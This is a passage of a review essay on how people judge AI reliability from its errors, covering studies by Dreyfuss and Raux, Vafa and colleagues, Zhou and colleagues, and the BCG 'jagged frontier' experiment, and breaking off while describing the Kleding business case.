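### Jackets, laptops and diagrams

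Later studies have reproduced the effect of easy errors on people's beliefs about an AI better than the effect on their behaviour. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed people 30 sentences from shoppers' descriptions, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and asked whether the label was right. Ten sentences were easy ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), ten were difficult, and ten were impossible, meaning that earlier readers had split about evenly between the two labels. Three invented classifiers each mislabelled eight sentences, so all were 73% accurate, but one made all its mistakes on easy sentences, another on difficult ones and the third on impossible ones.

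The 45 people who saw each classifier estimated its accuracy at 66%, 73% and 78% respectively. They got no feedback, so only the mistakes they noticed could lower their estimates. They noticed nearly all the mistakes on easy sentences, where they accepted 21% of the labels and 20% were right. On the impossible sentences, they accepted 67% of the labels, though only 20% were right.

Participants accepted 91% of the classifier's correct labels on difficult sentences after easy errors and 90% after errors on impossible sentences, so there was no sign that easy errors had made them distrust it elsewhere. Several said they went along with the label when in doubt. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make people rely on an aid more, even when they would do better without it, while errors they can see make them rely on it less. In the classifier study, the difficulty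 of the task seems to have had the stronger effect. But the study is a weak test of how people treat advice, because participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels and had nothing to lose by agreeing.

Participants in the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues bid real money to use an AI. Each participant first watched the AI attempt ten diagrams, with all its failures either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. For each new diagram, she then stated the most she would pay to use the AI, which would win her 50 cents if it succeeded. The program drew a random price and charged her that price only if her bid was at least as high. This procedure rewards people for bidding what the attempt is worth to them.

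The researchers preregistered a prediction that failures on easy diagrams would lower bids more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). People's stated expectations of AI's performance did fall more after easy failures (*p* = 0.036, in a test only for a difference in the predicted direction).

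This doesn't refute the 2006 result, because the bids were an insensitive measure. To someone who cares only about the average payoff, an attempt that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. Yet average bids were 27 cents among people who had seen one failure and 21 cents among those who had seen five. Since four extra failures lowered bids by only 6 cents, the position of the failures could hardly have changed them much. The comparison also averaged over easy and complex diagrams. Someone who had realised that the AI fails on simple diagrams would bid less for those and more for complex ones, and her average could match that of someone who had learned the opposite. The 2006 studies found the extra disagreement specifically on difficult trials.

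The prediction did hold among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In that group, those who had seen five easy failures bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but it makes sense if people who follow AI have already heard that it fails at simple things. Participants in 2006 would have had less reason to expect such failures.

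Feedback may also explain part of the difference between the studies. Participants in the diagram experiment saw the result of every demonstration and then a summary with the percentage of errors, so a failure on a complex diagram was as visible as one on a simple diagram. The jacket and laptop readers had to find the errors themselves, and the position of the errors changed their estimates by up to 12 percentage points. Easy errors may therefore do some of their damage because they are the only errors people can see. A cleaner test would show people the outcome of every trial and then compare how often they follow the aid on difficult trials alone.

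## Maths questions and a parenting chatbot: judging AI by what people find hard

People in the 2006 studies who saw an aid miss easy targets also distrusted it on difficult ones. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) built a formal model of this inference and tested it with school maths questions and a chatbot that advises parents. They attribute it to "human projection", the assumption that whatever predicts a person's performance also predicts an AI's.

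### Ability as a single scale

In the model, the user believes that an AI's ability in a subject is a single number, *θ*, and that every task has a difficulty, *δ*. The chance of success, *p*(*θ*, *δ*), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Examiners make the same assumptions when they estimate a pupil's ability from a standardised test.

The model also needs an assumption about how much each result reveals. Take a strong pupil and a weak one. Both pass most easy questions, so an easy pass hardly separates them, whereas a hard pass is much more likely to come from the strong pupil. Both often fail hard questions, but the strong pupil almost never fails an easy one, so an easy failure points to the weak pupil. Formally, the strong pupil's success rate divided by the weak pupil's rises with difficulty, and so does the strong pupil's failure rate divided by the weak pupil's. (The February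 2025 version of the paper has the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but its conclusions need this one.)

A user who judges an AI this way knows how hard a task is for people, *δ*ᴴ, but not how hard it is for the AI, *δ*ᴬ. She projects human difficulty onto the AI, so her estimate of the AI's difficulty is a mixture of the two, *λδ*ᴴ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ᴬ. At *λ* = 1 she treats human difficulty as the AI's difficulty, and at *λ* = 0 she estimates the AI's difficulty correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the mixture from a user who starts from human difficulty and corrects it with noisy evidence about the AI. The noisier her evidence, and the surer she was at the start that the AI resembles people, the closer *λ* is to 1.

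Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong one to get 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak one 80% and 20%. In fact this AI gets 80% of both kinds right. (The numbers are only an illustration.) After a single result, she reasons as follows:

| What she sees | Chance that the AI is strong | Her estimate for a hard question | Actual chance on a hard question |
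|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| It passes an easy question | 55% | 48% | 80% |
| It passes a hard question | 78% | 59% | 80% |
| It fails a hard question | 27% | 34% | 80% |
| It fails an easy question | 9% | 25% | 80% |

Her arithmetic is correct at every step. But if she gets 40% of hard questions right herself, she will stop using the AI on them after it fails one easy question, even though it answers hard questions correctly twice as often as she does. Failing the easy question did not change its chances on the hard ones.

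### Predicting ChatGPT's marks

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international maths test for schools, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. About 40 adults recruited online answered each question, and the researchers measured its difficulty by the share who got it wrong. They then gave each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty.

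In December 2023, 911 other participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant answered ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT (or the person) had got each one right, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Neither group knew about the other, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly and a person 64%, but they still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the questions people find hard. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy ones and too pessimistic for the hard ones. When a participant rated ChatGPT's chance 10 points higher on one question than on another, it was only 0.6 points more likely to be right. For predictions about people, the difference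 was 5.8 points.

Next, each participant predicted the result on one very hard question, saw whether ChatGPT had passed or failed a different question, and predicted again. As expected from the model, seeing ChatGPT pass a hard question raised their predictions more than seeing it pass an easy one, and seeing it fail an easy question lowered them more than seeing it fail a hard one. In the regression estimates, the effects of easy and hard questions differed by about 13 percentage points for passes and 5 for failures.

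The larger effect is less convincing because, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out, participants may also have reasoned directly from one question to a similar one. The question they had to predict was always hard, so similarity alone would lead them to raise their estimates after a pass on another hard question. Similarity can't explain the effect of failures, because an easy question is less like the hard one, yet failing it lowered estimates more. So the best evidence for the model is an effect of 5 points, which fits the weak results that Anthis and colleagues got with diagrams.

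Three quarters of these participants had never interacted with an AI, so human difficulty was a reasonable first guide to what it could do. Dreyfuss and Raux take no position on whether projection is a bias. A user who ignored difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would eventually judge the AI more accurately, but she might need far longer.

### How a wrong picture survives experience

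In the adoption model, more experience may not correct a bad first guess. Suppose the user in the example gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right on her own, and the AI still gets 80% of both. If half the questions are hard, she gets 85% right overall by using the AI only for those, compared with 65% working alone and 80% using the AI for everything.

Suppose she first tries the AI on easy questions. It gets 80% right, as she expects of a weak AI, so she concludes that it would get only 20% of hard questions right and never tries it on them. Asking it more easy questions makes her more certain.

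If she starts with hard questions instead, the AI gets 80% right, which is better than she expected even of a strong AI. She concludes that it is strong and hands over the easy questions too, expecting it to get 98% of them right. It gets only 80%, which should make her doubt that it is strong. But she still thinks it is, because a weak AI would be very unlikely to do this well on hard questions, and she ends up 5 points short of her best result.

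Dreyfuss and Raux prove the general version for a user who projects completely (*λ* = 1). They look for Berk–Nash equilibria, in which the user's choice is best given her belief, and her belief fits the results of that choice as well as her model allows. Using no AI is always an equilibrium, because a user who never tries the AI sees nothing to contradict her low opinion of it. Using it for only one of the two kinds of task is never an equilibrium, because if she thinks it is better than people at one kind, she must think it is better at both. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its combined record on both kinds is good enough, which can happen even when people are better at the easy tasks. In an extension where the technology improves over time, such users adopt AI later than they should and then use it for too much.

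The theorem assumes the user never doubts that ability is a single scale, however badly this fits what she sees, but real users may notice the mismatch.

### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the adoption model in August 2024 with two sets drawn from the same maths questions. People got 78% of the "blue" questions and 23% of the "green" ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times, 30 for each colour, whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Then they made one final choice for ten questions of each colour.

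Half of them worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the researchers called the same system a "black box" and described it without any reference to a human being. They expected the black box to reduce projection. The final choices were these, with the number of right answers each would bring on average:

| Final choice | Right answers out of 20 | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
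|---|---|---|---|
| AI for green questions only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| Either of the other choices | 10.1 or fewer | 11% | 12% |

The human-like presentation more than doubled the share of people who delegated everything to the AI (*p* = 0.016). The black box also lowered participants' expectations in general, but the difference in delegation remained when the researchers controlled for initial beliefs.

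Still, more than half of Morgan's users made the best choice, which nobody who projects completely would do under the model. Luck could also explain some of the over-adoption without any projection. If a participant gave half of the blue questions to people and half to the AI, the AI would come out ahead by luck about one time in six, which is close to the 15% in the black-box group.

The participants' stated beliefs also changed more than the theory suggests. At the start, Morgan's users expected it to get 89% of blue and 79% of green questions right. By the end they expected 71% and 70%, so on average they had stopped expecting it to do worse on harder questions. They hadn't learned that people did better on the blue questions, where they estimated that people got 72% right.

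These results come from a second, smaller sample. In a first sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who handed everything over, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants who misjudged which colour of question people find harder. They then repeated the experiment and told participants that blue questions were grade-school level and green ones high-school level. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the first results, and the improvement in the second sample was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). The two presentations also differed in several ways at once, so the name, the logo or the typing effect could be responsible.

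### Baby food instead of car seats

The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a parent's question to a stored question and shows the answer saved with it, which staff have checked. When it picks the wrong stored question, the parent gets a good answer to a question they didn't ask.

Two parents asked Dewey which car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install a seat, and the other got advice on baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux call that kind of error more reasonable. They measured reasonableness by asking parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. Other parents rated how useful each answer was. The researchers used five pairs of real conversations in which both answers had the same low median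 usefulness but differed in reasonableness.

They then showed 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to conceive three useful answers followed by two useless ones. One group saw the more reasonable errors and the other saw the less reasonable ones. Both groups lost confidence, but after the less reasonable errors, expected accuracy fell by 80% more and trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. In the first group 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% in the second (*p* = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second used it, so the evidence on use is thin.

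In all five pairs, raters found the less reasonable answer less useful on average, by 0.3 points overall on a five-point scale. With about 26 raters per answer, none of the five differences was significant alone, but all five are unlikely to have gone the same way by chance. Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for the ratings and still found a gap of about 9 points in the choice of link.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the gap in their trust can't reflect its quality. The gap may even work against users, because reasonable errors are harder to notice. In one pair of wrong answers, parents had asked whether a baby with Covid would be all right. The less reasonable answer was about vaccine approval, which a parent would immediately see was irrelevant. The more reasonable one was about infection during pregnancy and described the risks to the baby as quite low. A worried parent could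 easily mistake that for an answer to her question, so she would be better off with the vaccine answer, even though less reasonable errors made people trust Dewey less.

### Is AI performance still unrelated to human difficulty?

Projection misleads users only to the extent that the AI's successes are unrelated to human difficulty. In the main text, Dreyfuss and Raux report that ChatGPT's performance on the 414 questions was uncorrelated with difficulty, and an appendix adds two other chatbots of the time. The table shows how much the success rate changed for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a question wrong. The chatbot figures are rounded.

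| | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, as participants expected | −3.2 points |
| ChatGPT, actual | −1 point (not significant) |
| GPT-4, actual | −1 point (*p* < 0.1) |
| Bard, actual | −3 points (*p* < 0.01) |

People who expected Google's chatbot, Bard, to do worse on questions that humans find harder would have been nearly right about how its success rate fell. Even for ChatGPT, the margin of error includes a decline almost as steep as the one participants expected. The premise that human difficulty is a poor guide to AI performance therefore held roughly for ChatGPT, but was doubtful from the start as a claim about AI in general. Dreyfuss and Raux say they don't mean it as a general claim, and point instead to Moravec's paradox, a wider mismatch between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines.

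Newer studies give mixed answers. *RIDE* (2025) compares human difficulty ratings of competition maths problems with the average accuracy of language models. It finds a rank correlation of −0.52, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated as harder. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of task and language and finds a correlation of similar strength, 0.52 on average and 0.47 for GPT-5. But *HUME* compares whole tasks, and a user who knows which tasks are harder still has to guess which answers within a task are wrong.

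*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates how hard individual questions are for language models from the models' own results. For most sets of questions, these estimates show little or no positive correlation with human-based measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, the correlation is mostly absent or negative. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), on AI that marks pupils' short answers, reports that models were no more reliable on the questions where human markers agreed with each other. But markers can disagree because a question is vague rather than hard to answer.

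How hard people find a task is thus a moderate guide to how hard AI will find it for some kinds of task, and almost no guide for others. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. None of these studies covers the most capable models of autumn 2026. Asking a current model what people find hard may not help much either. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test.

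If the correlation has grown, projection does less harm, but a user who understands the AI may also gain less from it. Suppose that in the earlier example the AI's errors were more human-like, so that it got 98% of easy questions and 62% of hard ones right, which is still 80% overall. A user who tried it on easy questions would correctly conclude that it is strong and hand everything over. That is now her best policy, and she would get 80% right. With the AI that got 80% of both kinds right, a user who projected would get 80%, or 65% if she gave up on it, while one who understood it could reach 85%, because it was good at the questions she found hard.

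On questions where an AI is nearly always right, such as school maths for GPT-4, the pattern of its few errors matters less. If it beats people on both easy and hard questions, the best policy is to use it for everything, and the only trap left in the adoption model is never trying it. Users who still expect a third of its answers to the hardest questions to be wrong, as participants did in 2023, would waste time checking those answers.

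## Nineteen thousand guesses about where a language model will succeed

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected guesses across dozens of subjects to see what patterns they follow. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, they did not assume that people judge an AI's ability on a single scale. Someone who sees a language model answer one question, rightly or wrongly, forms a belief about whether it would get another question right. Vafa and colleagues call the rule linking the observed answer to this belief the human generalization function. They write *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) for the person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after she has seen its answer to question *x′*.

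### The survey

The researchers took 16,347 questions from two collections that developers use to test language models. MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from law to mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied another 22 tasks meant to be difficult for language models, for a total of 79. Participants recruited online estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions and received $2.50.

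In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs didn't change anyone's beliefs. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. This produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test, they collected at least eight judgements on each of 492 further pairs and counted the majority view on each pair as one judgement, for a total of 18,972.

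The prediction program takes both questions and whether the model got the first one right, and estimates the chance that a person's belief about the second will change. Vafa and colleagues scored several such programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a pair of questions that changed people's beliefs above a pair that didn't, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Program | AUC on the 492 test pairs |
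|---|---|
| Uses only whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| Also uses whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 |
| BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on the survey | 0.81 |
| Llama-2 13B, a larger model, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |

People's guesses therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the wording of the questions. GPT-4's low score is not very informative, since it saw ten examples and BERT saw thousands. BERT's 0.81 is probably too high for ordinary questions, because two thirds of the test pairs came from the top 1% of the ranking and the rest from the bottom 1%. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed the majority's belief, so at least a third of the top-ranked pairs did not.

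BERT's predictions also fit the earlier studies of trust. The average predicted probability that people would change their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would make people reconsider whether the model could do complex chemistry, while a right answer would make little difference. One participant explained changing their mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

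### Where the guesses go wrong

Some of the most misleading right answers came from Llama-2 70B, Meta's 2023 model. It worked out a quantity from an economics textbook but failed at basic arithmetic. It correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy, but it couldn't identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong. In each case, participants who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would also correctly answer the question it then failed. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes people making the same inference in everyday use, when they see language models compose poems and assume they won't get simple sums wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), co-authored by Vafa, documents models that correctly answer the key questions about a concept without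 understanding it.

People may be better at predicting when another person will succeed than when a language model will. In a small side study, participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from people and which from language models. Their confident predictions that the answerer would get the next question right were correct more often when the answerer was a person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article, presents this as a general finding, but it rests on two tasks and answers from 15 people.

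### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually compare models on a fixed list of questions. Vafa and colleagues argue for comparing them on the questions people would choose to give each model. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but after seeing the second solve a multivariable problem, she trusts it with all mathematics.

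Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and she gains one point for a right answer. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

| | Arithmetic only | Arithmetic and multivariable calculus |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to all 300 questions | 100 | 200 |
| Questions she hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers she receives | 0 | 100 |
| Her total if a wrong answer costs half a point | 100 | 150 |
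| Her total if a wrong answer costs 4 points | 100 | −200 |

The second model correctly answers every question that the first one does and twice as many overall, yet she does worse with it whenever a mistake hurts her more than a right answer helps. Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers everything another does, provided that the stronger model sometimes fails and the weaker one sometimes succeeds. The proof uses a hypothetical user who asks the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

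The researchers scored eight real models on how well people's beliefs would match their successes and failures. A model earns *b*, the person's belief that it would be right, for each correct answer and *α*(1 − *b*) for each wrong one, where *α* is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers divided the total by its maximum, so a model scores 1 if people predict its successes and failures perfectly. A user should delegate only when her belief is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is 80% for the clerk's receipts (*α* = 4).

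| Model | Score at a 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at 50% and 90% but worst at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

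The evidence for this is thin. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. That doubt averages about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions and give no margins of error. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think. The direction of the difference makes sense, because a better model gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations even on questions it will fail.

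The score also barely rewards a model for making fewer mistakes, because dividing by the maximum removes most of the advantage. Suppose GPT-4 gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and Alpaca gets 70 wrong, and people hand over questions in proportion to how likely they think the model is to answer correctly. GPT-4 then gives them about 19 wrong answers and Alpaca about 43. People would be safer with GPT-4, even though their beliefs may fit it slightly less well.

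### Failures on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how errors changed across families of models as developers improved them. They tested 32 models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, from those of 2020 to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open research project. Developers had made some of these models larger, with more training data and computing power, and had trained some further to follow instructions. The researchers collected about 4.2 million answers on five kinds of task: additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and changes to a text, such as shortening a schedule. They phrased each question in 15 ways.

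To place all these questions on one scale, they asked people how likely an average person would be to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18 out of 100, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97. They then measured "difficulty concordance", which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. A strong correlation with difficulty doesn't guarantee this. If a model's success rate falls steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, the correlation is strong, but a user can't be sure of its answers at any level.

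The correlation with difficulty was high for nearly all the models, unlike for ChatGPT in Dreyfuss and Raux's maths test. Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, which included adding numbers of up to 100 digits, so a correlation was easier to find. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which the models stopped making errors. Every LLaMA model got less than 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although on science it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

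The researchers also counted how often a model avoided a question instead of answering it wrongly. Avoidance was common in the early GPT models but had almost disappeared in GPT-4, where wrong answers had replaced much of it. Avoidance rarely increased with difficulty, so the models gave users little warning on the hardest questions. Much of the early avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, which probably reflected incompetence more than caution. But users can see that such a reply is useless, while a wrong sum of two 100-digit numbers is hard to tell from a correct one.

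In a separate study, people judged whether a model's answers were correct, with the option of saying they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. The only questions on which they rarely did so were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more wrong answers in chemistry. But people can't learn where a model fails from errors they don't notice.

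"Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore means that the models had no error boundary users could find, not that they were less accurate. The larger and further-trained models were right more often, and the further-trained ones depended less on the phrasing of a question.

### What has changed since 2024

All the models in both studies are now out of date. Soon after publication, Zhou and colleagues posted dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened, but not how often. Nobody seems to have repeated either study in full on models from 2025 and 2026, though several newer papers cover parts of the question.

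*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which the share of examinees who got each one wrong is public. When the models could reason at length before answering, Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% right, GPT-5.1 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 87.6%. Gemini failed about two questions, too few to form a pattern that a user could learn. For the strongest models, the error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the human error rate. The fitted line for GPT-5.1 predicts no errors on questions that fewer than a fifth of examinees got wrong.

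That looks like the reliable zone Zhou and colleagues couldn't find, but the exam is a weak test of it. Error rates are public only for the questions worth three or four points, so the easiest ones are missing from the analysis. Long reasoning also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In three models with openly available weights, this happened in 2.0% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the model, on 204 questions that fewer than 60% of examinees had got wrong. Where a model fails also depends heavily on its settings. GPT-5.1 got only 8.8% of the 339 questions right with reasoning switched off, so someone who learned its limits in one mode would badly misjudge them in the other.

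The mismatch is larger on word puzzles. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although people find them easy. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test using Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed, and the researchers couldn't pinpoint why. A user who expected it to fail where people do would rely on it too little for those puzzles.

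Models are not yet good at warning users about likely errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that, on 1,140 programming tasks, every model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the very hardest graduate economics problems as hard, but otherwise their difficulty ratings hardly tracked their own success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a more promising method, in which simple classifiers use a model's internal activity before it answers to predict whether it will succeed. The difficulty they detect differs systematically from human judgements, so they could warn users about failures that people wouldn't expect.

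Zhou and colleagues proposed training models directly for difficulty concordance and for errors that people can catch. There seems to be no published model trained this way. It would need large amounts of data on what people find hard, which models can't yet supply. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the real difficulty for people, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. Developers would also need to be careful about how they raise concordance. They can do it by removing errors on easy questions, which helps everyone, but also by letting the model fail on hard questions it could have solved, which would make it easier to understand but less useful.

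### Would daily users guess better?

Participants in the survey saw one answer from a model they couldn't identify. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen hundreds of answers and remembers some of its failures, so we may learn little about her beliefs from a short survey. Vafa and colleagues partly accept this objection. They studied generalisation from single questions and expect people's beliefs to change over time. Rambachan told MIT that people may improve by using language models more.

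Experience does change people's general opinion of language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices doing laboratory work sent language models an average of 23 prompts a day. Between the second and eighth weeks, their belief that the models were helping them fell. Over the same weeks, participants who had only the internet came to believe more strongly that a language model would have helped them. This difference supports the objection. But the participants were judging how useful the models were overall, and a user can learn that without learning which answers to doubt.

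There is less evidence that experience teaches people to predict individual answers. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, built an online game in which visitors estimate the chance that GPT-4 will answer a question correctly. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), their predictions were only marginally better than chance. The visitors probably knew more about AI than the average survey participant, although Carlini may have chosen questions that were unusually hard to predict. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted a chatbot's behaviour slightly worse after talking to it for ten minutes. But the study tested predictions of its manner, not its correctness, and ten minutes provides much less experience than daily use.

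Heavy users may also form a general opinion of a model instead of learning its particular strengths and weaknesses. One person interviewed for *Beyond Tools* (2025) valued a language model's "averageness" because they believed it guaranteed a minimum of competence for little effort. That belief would be wrong for the easy questions that Zhou and colleagues found models answering incorrectly.

How much people learn from daily use probably depends on whether they can see the model's errors. A programmer whose code crashes finds out quickly, as Kelly's trivia players did when they saw the scores. Someone who asks for a summary of a report she hasn't read may never learn that it was wrong, so after a year she could still be guessing much like the survey participants. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes a direct test that asks users how often a model would succeed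 on various prompts and compares their estimates with its actual record. Repeating this with the same people over several months would show whether their guesses about individual tasks improve or only their opinion of the model as a whole.

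## Consultants and nurses whose AI helps on some cases and misleads on others

Most people in the studies so far judged an AI on tasks that had nothing to do with their work. Professionals who use AI in their own field should have an advantage, because they can often tell from experience when an answer is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm that accepts about 1% of its applicants. In May and June 2023, the consultants did realistic tasks, and some of them could use GPT-4. The term "jagged frontier" comes from this study, which first appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

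The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants without management duties. Each did a baseline task without AI, then a main task under one of three randomly assigned conditions. One group continued without AI. Another could use GPT-4, the most capable model of the time, through a chat window much like ChatGPT's. A third had GPT-4 and a "prompt engineering overview" of videos and documents on how to use it effectively. Everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5%, earned credit towards their annual bonus, but nobody earned anything for speed. The firm also told the supervisors of the top 20% how well they had done.

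The researchers gave 385 consultants a set of tasks that they expected GPT-4 to do well, and gave the other 373 a business case designed so that GPT-4 would fail.

### Eighteen tasks about a new shoe

The 385 consultants imagined that they worked for a footwear company. They had 90 minutes for 18 tasks, such as proposing ten shoes for a neglected market, dividing customers into segments and writing a press release. Business school students graded each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The averages were these:

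| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of the tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, reached the last task 25.1% sooner and scored about 32% higher for quality. The 2023 working paper reported a quality gain of over 40%, which *Harnessing Abundance* (2026) still repeats. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the gain as "as much as 40%".

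The percentage gain in a grade depends on who does the grading. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it put the AI users ahead by 1.2 and 1.3 points, close to the 1.3 and 1.5 points from the student graders. But GPT-4 gave the control group a higher average than the students did, 7.1, so the gains were 17% and 19% instead of 30% and 34%. The paper also reports a rank statistic that doesn't depend on how generous the graders are. It implies that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 outscored one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% of the time if she had also received the overview. The gain is large by all these measures, and it was a little larger still when graders with experience in footwear design marked all 18 answers.

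Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) stresses that AI helped weaker consultants most. Those in the lower half at baseline improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. Part of this difference is probably unrelated to AI, because people who do badly on one short task are often unlucky and do better on the next. In the paper's regressions, consultants who scored one point higher at baseline scored only 0.17 points higher on the main task on average, so the baseline was a poor measure of lasting skill.

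### The spreadsheet that looked complete

The business case was about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Each consultant received a spreadsheet of financial data for the three brands and a file of interviews with company insiders. Consultants had up to an hour to write the chief executive a note of 500 to 750 words recommending one brand to invest in for revenue growth, and they could hand it in as soon as they finished. Only one of the three brands was the right answer.

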